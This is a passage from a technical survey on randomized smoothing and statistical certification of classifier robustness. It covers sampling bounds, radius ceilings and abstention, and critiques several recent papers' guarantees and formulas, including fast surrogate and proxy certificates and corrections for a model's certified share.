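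An attacker who can't change the vote may still make it close. If a perturbation leaves the top class with 51% of the vote and the runner-up with 49%, PREDICT with 1,000 copies abstains more than 99% of the time. Cohen and colleagues point out this weakness and suggest certifying a margin instead of a bare majority. The formula for the share of c after an attack implies that keeping this share at 60% or more reduces the certified radius by 0.25σ. PREDICT with 1,000 copies then abstains only about 0.1% of the time.

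### CERTIFY returns a class and a radius

In the notation used so far, CERTIFY works as follows:

1. Draw a small batch, usually 100 copies, take its most common class as c, and discard the batch.
2. Draw a large fresh batch, usually 100,000 copies, and count those that receive any class other than c.
3. Compute U, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound on p at level α.
4. If U is below one half, return c with the radius σΦ⁻¹(1 − U). Otherwise abstain.

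If 1,000 of the 100,000 copies disagree with c and α is 0.001, U is about 0.011 and the radius is 2.29σ. If we knew that p was exactly 0.01, the radius would be 2.33σ, so at this sample size the uncertainty about p reduces the radius by less than 2%.

The two batches are separate because the winner of a vote has usually received slightly more than its expected share. Suppose that two classes are practically tied and the program draws 100 copies at α = 0.001. A certificate then requires at least 66 votes. A class chosen beforehand reaches 66 with probability 0.09%, but the probability that either class reaches it is 0.18%, which is above α. If step 1 chooses the wrong class, CERTIFY still nearly always abstains, because that class has at most half of the vote and U therefore falls below one half with probability at most α.

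With probability at least 1 − α, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a class that g predicts everywhere within the radius. The only randomness is in the count from step 2. If p is at most U, the theorem covers every perturbation at once, so the error rate doesn't grow with the number of possible attacks, and the guarantee holds even if the attacker has read the certificate. It also applies at run time, when the arriving image may already contain an attack. If the clean original lies within the certified radius of that image, the vote on the original would have been the same.

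α does not cover whether c is the true label. Nor does it cover a later run of PREDICT on a perturbed image, which has its own α and may abstain.

CERTIFY sometimes abstains on votes that are quite safe, because it treats all the disagreeing copies as if they belonged to a single rival class. Cohen and colleagues' full theorem uses the runner-up's share as well:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is the share of the top class and p_B that of the runner-up. If the top class has 45% of the vote and no other class has more than 5%, this gives a radius of 0.76σ, but CERTIFY abstains. With only two classes, nothing is lost.

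### The ceiling on the radius

Suppose that h returns c for every possible image. The true radius is then infinite, but no finite number of copies can establish that. After n unanimous votes, the lower bound on the share of c is α^(1/n), so the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For α = 0.001 this is 1.50σ with 100 copies, 2.46σ with 1,000, 3.20σ with 10,000 and 3.81σ with 100,000. The ceiling rises so slowly because the tails of the normal distribution are thin. Each further step outwards needs a much smaller κ, and the number of copies grows in proportion to 1/κ. (Cohen and colleagues put the cost of a radius of 4σ at about 100,000 samples, but their own formula gives the 218,000 in the table.)

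In their graphs, the share of certified images declines gradually as the radius increases, then drops suddenly to zero because of the ceiling. The radius at which this happens depends on n, α and σ, not on the network, so the drop does not indicate a failure of the network.

In *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) found that, below the ceiling, using 10 to 100 times fewer copies commonly reduces the radius by about 20% at the same confidence. Their approximation replaces p with p plus z standard errors, where z is the normal quantile for α. At p = 0.05 and α = 0.001, it gives a radius of 1.62σ with 100,000 copies and 1.47σ with 1,000, about 10% less.

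Like the Wald interval, the approximation fails for the most stable inputs. At p = 0 it would predict no loss, but the ceiling falls by 35% when the number of copies drops from 100,000 to 1,000. The theorem excludes this case by requiring p to stay away from 0.

Seferis and colleagues use the normal approximation to predict the radius but compute the certificate from a Clopper–Pearson bound, so the finite-sample guarantee mostly still holds with the smaller sample. However, their version of the algorithm chooses the class from the same copies that it counts, which can double the error rate when two classes are nearly tied. They also propose to stop sampling when more copies seem unlikely to help, and a sample size chosen that way needs one of the corrections for optional stopping.

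### Abstentions belong in the score

Cohen and colleagues report *certified accuracy* at a radius r, the share of all test images for which CERTIFY returns the correct class with a radius of at least r. An abstention counts as a failure.

Measuring accuracy only on the images PREDICT answers would make smaller samples look better. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. With 100 copies, it was right on 65% of all images and 74% of those it answered. As the sample grows and the abstentions disappear, both figures approach the smoothed classifier's own accuracy of 67%. Accuracy on answered images falls because PREDICT starts answering the close calls it had skipped.

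A high abstention rate is also a fault in itself. A filter that abstains on most traffic leaves someone else to decide what to do with it, and an attacker who can make the filter abstain on chosen inputs gains something without changing any votes.

### Adding noise only where the attacker can

Some abstentions come from adding noise to features that an attacker can't set directly. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, studied language models that read a description of a network connection and classify it as normal or as a type of attack. A remote attacker can directly set some features, such as the sizes of the packets they send, but not others, such as how many bytes the server returns. Li adds noise only to the features that the attacker can set directly.

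On the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset, 14 of the 25 features are of this kind. With a fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B model and σ = 0.25, adding noise to all the features led to abstention on 68% of test connections. Restricting the noise to the 14 features reduced abstention to 8% and raised certified accuracy at a distance of 0.05 from 4% to 76%.

Much of this gain comes from the training, because Li had trained the model on noise in only the 14 features, not all 25. When he trained a second model on noise in every feature and tested it the same way, it reached 57%, and the advantage shrank from 72 points to 19. On another dataset, HIKARI-2021, the LLaMA3 model trained on noise in every feature did better, with 99% compared with 82%, and its certificates covered more kinds of change.

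On a third dataset, RT-IoT2022, the classifier still abstained on 78% of connections under the restricted noise. Training with four noisy copies of each example instead of two cut this to 12%. Stable predictions under the noise seem to matter more than the choice of features.

Li gets the usual finite-sample guarantee by drawing 20 copies to choose the class and 200 fresh ones for a Clopper–Pearson bound at α = 0.001. The proof of the radius carries over unchanged to the smaller set of features, but the certificate does not cover any attack that works through the features Li leaves out. An attacker can influence these only indirectly, as with timing statistics that depend on both sides of the connection.

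The median certified radius for LLaMA3 on CIC-IDS-2018 was 0.456, the largest radius that 200 votes can give at σ = 0.25. At least half of the certified connections therefore had a unanimous vote. Li takes the median as a sign of a genuine margin, but it reflects the sample size. A batch of 1,000 would have allowed radii up to 0.62.

Covering an attacker who can change each of the 14 features by up to 0.05 requires a radius of 0.05 × √14, or 0.187. The LLaMA3 model's prediction was correct and certified at that radius for 69.4% of connections.

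### Predicting the vote instead of taking it

Two methods from 2026 avoid most of the sampling at run time. *RRISE* trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the outcome of the vote from the clean image. Before training, it draws 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and records the share of votes for each class, which the surrogate learns to reproduce. A new image then takes one run of the surrogate instead of 10,000 runs of the base classifier. Even counting the preparation, *RRISE* uses less computation in total than drawing 10,000 copies of every new image once it has processed 50,000 to 100,000 images.

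The surrogate can be overconfident, so the method corrects its predictions. On a separate set of calibration images, the program measures how far the surrogate's top share exceeds a Clopper–Pearson lower bound from real votes. It picks an offset large enough to cover this excess on all but a chosen fraction of those images, then subtracts the offset from every later predicted top share before computing the radius.

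CERTIFY has at most a probability α of issuing a false certificate on any input, whereas the surrogate's error rate is an average over inputs that resemble the calibration set. An image on which the surrogate is badly overconfident gets the same false certificate every time. *RRISE* acknowledges that the guarantee may fail if the inputs change after calibration. An attacker who chooses the inputs is a particularly bad case, because they can search for images that fool the surrogate, which is itself an ordinary network.

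The main comparison also permits a failure rate of 25%. At that rate, *RRISE* reports certified accuracy within 0.84 percentage points of real sampling on all four image collections. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, certified accuracy is 33.91%, so the permitted failures could in principle make up nearly three quarters of the certified correct images.

The results are inconsistent at stricter levels. For a failure rate of 1% on CIFAR-100, the offset is 0.76. The surrogate's top share can't exceed 1, so the corrected share can't exceed 0.24, and a certificate needs more than 0.5. No prediction could be certified, yet the reported accuracy stays at 33.91%. The same happens on Tiny ImageNet, where the offset is 0.66 and the reported accuracy stays at 27.43%. These figures evidently ignore the correction, so the close match at the 25% level is hard to trust as well.

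*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the votes with a formula. The method runs the network once and approximates it near x by a linear function, which gives an approximate normal distribution for the network's outputs under noise. It converts this into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class probabilities. It then draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet, counts how often c has the highest probability, and applies a Clopper–Pearson bound to the count.

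The bound is valid for the samples it uses, but those samples are not votes of the base classifier. If the approximation puts the share of c at 99% and the true share is 30%, more samples only bring the estimate closer to 99%. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the normal one when the noise has little effect on the outputs. They don't bound the error of the linear approximation, and the radius doesn't account for that error or for the difference between the two distributions.

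Their own table suggests the error can be very large. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, with σ = 0.5, real sampling certified the correct class at radius zero for 8.4% of images, while the formula certified it for 85.4%. With 100,000 real votes, the Clopper–Pearson bound is within about half a percentage point of the observed share, so sampling error explains almost none of the gap. If both figures describe the same network, as the set-up indicates, the formula wrongly gave the correct class a majority on about 77% of the images, compared with a nominal error rate of 0.1%.

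Lin and colleagues present the gap as stronger robustness without noise training. They also report that the time per image fell from 691 seconds to 1.4 on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. On a data-centre graphics card, the formula took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, Voráček's betting sequence took 1.2, and a fixed batch of real votes took 9.8. With a noise-trained network, the betting sequence certified 63.6% of images at radius zero, against 63.4% for the fixed batch, and its error bound applies to the real votes.

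## From verdicts on single inputs to a score for a model

Someone choosing between two models wants one score for each, not 10,000 separate verdicts. The obvious score is the share of test inputs that the left-tail test certifies. This is not the share of inputs that are robust, because false certificates raise the score and undecided robust inputs lower it.

Undecided inputs can affect a model's score far more than false certificates. Suppose a test set has 8,000 inputs with p = 0.002 and 2,000 with p = 0.02, and the tester draws 299 copies of each at κ = 0.01 and α = 0.05. The test certifies about 4,400 of the robust inputs and about five of the others, so the certified share is about 44%, while the true share of robust inputs is 80%.

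### One guarantee per input, or one for all of them

The significance level α limits the chance of a false certificate for each non-robust input, but not the chance of at least one in the whole test set. In the example, each non-robust input has a 0.24% chance of a false certificate, but the chance of no false certificates among all 2,000 is below 1%. If their p were barely above κ, about 100 would get false certificates.

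A tester who wants to be 95% sure that *every* certificate is true can apply the union bound across inputs, in the same way as across planned looks. Each of the 10,000 tests then runs at a level of 0.05/10,000 = 0.000005. At κ = 0.01, this raises the minimum batch from 299 copies to 1,215.

The stricter level makes sense for a published list of inputs meant to contain no errors. Someone who relies on a single prediction, chosen without regard to the verdicts, needs only the guarantee for that input. A score doesn't need the stricter level either, because the tester can correct the share for the errors it may contain.

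### Correcting the certified share

In their 2024 paper, Mu and Lim propose a correction based on the law of total probability. Let T be the true share of robust inputs and C the share that the test certifies. Let f be the average chance that a non-robust input gets a certificate, and m the average chance that a robust input fails to get one. The certified inputs consist of robust inputs that the test didn't miss and non-robust inputs that it certified by mistake, so

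C = (1 − m)T + f(1 − T).

Solving for T gives

T = (C − f)/(1 − m − f).

Mu and Lim mistakenly put a plus sign before the last f in the denominator. From this they conclude that T lies between (C − α)/(1 + α) and C/(1 − α). Their 2025 paper repeats both the error and the bounds.

The lower bound survives the mistake. Since m can't be negative and f is at most α, C is at most T + α(1 − T), which rearranges to

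T ≥ (C − α)/(1 − α).

Mu and Lim's version divides the same numerator by a larger number, so it is still valid but looser. For C = 0.80 and α = 0.05, it gives 0.714 where the correct formula gives 0.789. If the test certifies every input, their bound is 0.905 and the correct one is 1.

The correct formula also limits how many certificates can be false. Since T is at least 0.789, at most 21.1% of inputs are non-robust. On average, at most 5% of those get certificates, so false certificates go to at most 1.05% of all inputs and make up at most 1.3% of the certificates. A high certified share is therefore evidence that most of the certificates are correct. In the earlier example, where only 54 of 1,000 inputs received certificates, up to 92% of the certificates could be false by the same reasoning.

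Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978, when W. J. Rogan and B. Gladen published it as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it from the same law, with the correct sign, and applies it to 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A validation study had found that the test detects 94.1% of infections and gives a negative result for 96.9% of uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, so more than half of the positive results were probably false.

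That estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself, mostly because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people. A binomial certificate needs no validation study for false positives, because its design limits their rate to α. But the tester can't tell from the design how many robust inputs the test misses, because that depends on how close their p is to κ, so the tester gets a range for T instead of a single estimate.

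### Undecided inputs and the upper bound

Mu and Lim's upper bound, C/(1 − α), assumes that the test fails to certify at most a share α of the robust inputs. The right-tail test limits false refutations to α, but it can also leave robust inputs undecided, and these aren't certified either. In the opening example, 80% of the inputs are robust, but C is 0.44 and the upper bound is 0.46.

They say to enlarge the sample until one of the tests rejects. This would leave no input undecided, but repeating the tests without adjustment can raise the error probability above α. A betting test keeps that probability at or below α, but some inputs will still be undecided when the sampling budget runs out.

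A valid upper bound has to come from the refuted inputs. Let R be their share. Every non-robust input might be refuted, and at most a share α of the robust ones are refuted by mistake, so R is at most (1 − T) + αT. Together with the lower bound, this gives

(C − α)/(1 − α) ≤ T ≤ (1 − R)/(1 − α).

With C = 0.80, R = 0.12 and α = 0.05, T is between 0.75/0.95 = 0.789 and 0.88/0.95 = 0.926. Mu and Lim's upper bound would be 0.842. The two upper bounds are equal only when no input is undecided, because R is then 1 − C.

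The width of the interval is the undecided share plus α, all divided by 1 − α. In the opening example, the interval runs from 0.41 to 0.97. Increasing each batch to 913 copies leaves far fewer inputs undecided and narrows the interval to about 0.76 to 0.88. For *PRoA*'s 500 images, where α was tiny, almost all of the width would come from the 14 undecided images.

A single score therefore loses information however it treats undecided inputs. Counting them as failures is safe for a guarantee but lowers a model's score when the tester draws too few samples to decide. Leaving them out raises the score of a model with many borderline inputs. Reporting C, R and the undecided share avoids both problems.

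### The error from a finite test set

The interval above treats C and R as long-run shares, but a tester observes them on a limited number of inputs. If these inputs are independent draws from the population of interest, and each gets its own fresh copies, the number of certificates is binomial, so Clopper–Pearson bounds also apply here. The tester puts a lower bound on C into the left side of the interval and a lower bound on R into the right side.

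With observed shares of 0.80 and 0.12, and a 2.5% chance of error for each bound, the results are:

| Test inputs | Lower bound on T | Upper bound on T |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.789 | 0.926 |
| 10,000 | 0.781 | 0.933 |
| 500 | 0.750 | 0.955 |

Cohen and colleagues give a related correction for smoothed classifiers, with 1 − α correctly in the denominator. If CERTIFY returns the correct class at the required radius for Y of m test images, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true certified share *of those images* is at least

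[Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/δ)/m) − ln(1/δ)/(3m)] / (1 − α).

The last two terms in the numerator allow for more false certificates than expected. On 500 ImageNet images with α = δ = 0.001, the correction lowers a score of 49% to about 48%. Cohen and colleagues call the difference negligible and report uncorrected scores. That is reasonable when α is this small, but the formula does not cover images outside the test set. With only 500 images, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, which is larger than the whole correction.

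### Tower robustness

The share of robust inputs still depends on κ, so scores with different thresholds aren't comparable. To remove this dependence, Mu and Lim propose *tower robustness*, the probability that the classifier is right on a random neighbour of a random input. By the tower law, which gives the score its name, this equals the accuracy within each neighbourhood, averaged across inputs. When the reference class is the true label, it is also 1 minus the average p.

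In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) had already defined the corresponding error rate as the "total statistical robustness metric". Mu and Lim contributed a way to bound the average using verdicts on single inputs.

Write A for the average accuracy. A robust input has an accuracy of at least 1 − κ in its neighbourhood, and any other input has at least 0, so A is at least (1 − κ)T. In the other direction, a robust input has an accuracy of at most 1 and any other input has less than 1 − κ, so A is at most 1 − κ(1 − T). Substituting the corrected bounds on T gives

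(1 − κ)(C − α)/(1 − α) ≤ A ≤ 1 − κ + κ(1 − R)/(1 − α).

With C = 0.80, R = 0.12 and κ = α = 0.05, the average accuracy is between 0.75 and 0.996. (When κ equals α, the lower bound is C − α.) This range is wide because a verdict records only whether an input's p is above or below κ. The model could fail on 6% of a non-robust input's neighbours or on all of them.

Inputs that a formal verifier has proved robust can raise the lower bound, since they contribute an accuracy of 1 instead of 1 − κ. Suppose a verifier proves half of the inputs robust, sampling certifies another 30% of the total, and κ = α = 0.05. The verified inputs contribute 0.5 and the rest contribute at least 0.95 × (0.3 − 0.05 × 0.5)/0.95 = 0.275, so the lower bound is 0.775, compared with 0.75 from sampling alone.

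### The 2025 experiments

Mu and Lim computed these bounds for six training methods, using the 10,000 test images in each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The methods were ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, TRADES, MART, Robey and colleagues' probabilistically robust learning, and Small-box, which trains a network so that a formal verifier can prove more of its predictions robust. The neighbourhoods allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

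On CIFAR-10, probabilistically robust learning had the highest lower bound, above 90.6%, followed by PGD training at just over 80%. On MNIST, every method except ordinary training and Small-box had a high bound. Small-box had one of the lowest bounds even when Mu and Lim combined formal proofs with sampling.

The best CIFAR-10 figure can't come from the paper's default settings of κ = α = 0.1. Even if the test certified every image, their formula would give

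0.9 × (1 − 0.1)/(1 + 0.1) = 0.736,

and the corrected formula would give 0.90. The 90.6% must therefore come from smaller settings or a different calculation. It is also nearly identical to the 90.63% for the same training method in the 2024 table. Mu and Lim present that earlier figure as a lower bound on the share of robust images, not on the average accuracy. At κ = 0.05, multiplying it by 1 − κ would give a lower bound of only 0.861 on the average. The ranking of the six methods may still be right, but the figure is poor evidence of a guarantee.

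### Does a smaller κ raise the bound?

Mu and Lim suggest that developers who want a better guarantee should reduce κ and α, and they report that doing so can raise the lower bound. They see this as a cure for score inflation, since a larger κ makes the usual share of robust inputs look better. One advantage of the bound is that, apart from sampling error, a developer can't push it above the true average by choosing a lenient threshold.

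However, a smaller κ raises the factor 1 − κ while lowering the number of inputs that qualify. Suppose 80% of inputs have p = 0.001, 15% have p = 0.03, and the classifier gets the remaining 5% wrong on every copy. The true average accuracy is 0.945. Even a tester who knew every p exactly would get these bounds:

| κ | Share of inputs with p ≤ κ | Lower bound on average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.855 |
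| 0.05 | 95% | 0.903 |
| 0.03 | 95% | 0.922 |
| 0.01 | 80% | 0.792 |
| 0.0005 | 0% | 0 |

The bound rises until κ reaches 0.03 and then collapses. With a limited number of copies, the bound can collapse sooner, because 299 copies are too few to certify anything once κ is below about 0.01.

Reducing α is usually the better choice because it requires few extra copies. But Mu and Lim found that reducing κ had more effect, which is hard to reconcile with their formula. If C stays at 0.9 and both settings start at 0.1, a small reduction in α raises the bound about twice as much as an equal reduction in κ. Reducing κ can't increase C, so it could have had more effect only if reducing α eliminated many certificates.

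### Why not estimate the average directly?

A tester can estimate average accuracy without verdicts by drawing one random neighbour of each test input, running the classifier once on each neighbour, and counting the correct answers. Mu and Lim acknowledge that this estimate is unbiased and justify their bounds by the need to control its variance.

The variance is small, though. With 9,400 correct answers from 10,000 independent inputs, the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson lower bound is about 0.936, less than half a percentage point below the observed 0.94. Computing this bound takes 10,000 runs of the classifier, while testing every input with 299 copies takes nearly three million and can still leave the average very uncertain, as the earlier range of 0.75 to 0.996 illustrates.

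Wang and colleagues (2019) report that sampling one neighbour per input is often accurate enough in practice. A tiny p is hard to estimate for a single input, but it hardly affects the average, which depends mostly on fragile inputs. The errors for individual inputs also tend to cancel out over a large test set.

For the population in the κ table, going from one neighbour to 100 for each of 10,000 inputs lowers the standard error of the average by only about 5%, from 0.00229 to 0.00217, and takes a hundred times as many runs. Most of the uncertainty comes from which inputs are in the test set, so a tester who can do more runs should use them on new inputs.

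Zhang and colleagues' PRBench already takes the direct approach and reports the average alongside the share of inputs within a tolerance. Reporting both makes sense because an average of 0.95 could mean that the model fails on 5% of every input's neighbours or on all the neighbours of 5% of inputs. The verdicts are useful for telling these cases apart, but using them to bound the average wastes much of the sampling they require.

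### Proxy certificates

One can also average certification errors. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) proposes a *proxy certificate*, which replaces the large batch at run time with a rule that takes little compute. The program still chooses the class by a vote over 50 noisy copies. It then draws one more and approves the prediction if the network's score for that class on that copy is above a threshold λ.

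To set λ, the program runs the full smoothing certificate on a calibration set of 200 to 500 unlabelled inputs. Any input that the full certificate accepts counts as safe. For the others, the program adds noise and checks whether the proxy would approve them. It chooses the smallest λ for which

(1 + number of such approvals)/(n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ),

where n is the size of the calibration set and r is the size of the attack. The right-hand side is α after the largest reduction needed to allow for an attacker, by the same shift of a normal distribution that gives the smoothing radius.

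The result guarantees that, on average, an attacker changes the prediction *and* the proxy approves it for at most a fraction α of future inputs. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, σ = 0.5, r = 0.14 and α = 0.05, the full certificate accepted 70.06% of images using 2,000 runs per image, while the proxy approved 56.11% using 51. For 2.29% of all images, the proxy approved the prediction but the full certificate did not.

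Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested a fallback that runs the full certificate only when the proxy rejects. This accepted 72.35% of images using 829 runs on average. That is 2.29 points more than the full certificate alone, which equals the proxy's error rate, so the extra images are ones the full certificate would not accept.

The method becomes harder to calibrate as the radius grows. At r = 0.75, the right-hand side of the condition is about 0.0008. The left-hand side is 1/(n + 1) even with no errors, so calibration needs about 1,200 inputs, more than the experiments used. This may explain why there is no result for the basic proxy at that radius. A version that draws 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration input avoids this reduction of α. With a vision transformer, it approved 38.9% of images at r = 0.75.

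As with *RRISE*, the guarantee is an average over inputs, so a proxy could falsely approve the same 5% of them nearly every time and still meet the guarantee. The 5% is also a share of all inputs, so if the proxy approves 56% of inputs, up to 9% of its approvals could be wrong.

Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate can exceed α for particular classes or for an unlucky calibration set. It was 5.79% for the vision transformer at r = 0. They also assume that the attacker can alter inputs but can't choose which clean inputs arrive. They recommend the method where occasional errors are tolerable, such as auditing a large dataset or deciding when to run the full certificate.

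### Reading robustness from confidence

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* removes the run-time test. The program draws a large sample of inputs and records, for each one, the network's confidence in its prediction and the distance to the nearest adversarial example, as estimated by an attack or a formal verifier. For a new input, it finds the smallest distance among sampled inputs with at least the same confidence and uses this as a lower bound on the new input's distance.

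For one confidence level and one distance fixed in advance, this is the exact binomial test with a count of zero. If none of 459 independent inputs at that confidence level has an adversarial example closer than that distance, then with 99% statistical confidence, fewer than 1% of such inputs have one. If the model is that confident on only 1% of inputs, finding 459 takes about 46,000 draws. The paper uses 989,534 draws because its guarantee covers every combination of confidence and distance at once, apart from confidence levels too rare to estimate. With a formal verifier, it uses a 5% limit and 31,635 draws because the verifier is much slower.

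The experiments covered 40 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In 211 of 230 runs, the test data were consistent with the guarantee. The other 19 runs are 8% of the total, compared with a nominal failure rate of 1%. Random variation in the test data explains some of them, and the paper suggests that a mismatch between the sample and the test data also contributed. The inputs it treated as independent were noisy copies of validation images, and a million copies of a few thousand images contain much less information than a million new images.

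Even a slight mismatch between the two distributions can make the guarantee very weak. If the probability of an event can differ by up to Λ between them, the paper's limit of 0.0001/0.01 = 1% becomes (0.0001 + Λ)/(0.01 − Λ), which is 12% for Λ = 0.001. The meaning of the guarantee also depends on how the program measures distance. An attack can miss the nearest adversarial example, so a bound based on PGD covers only what PGD would find.
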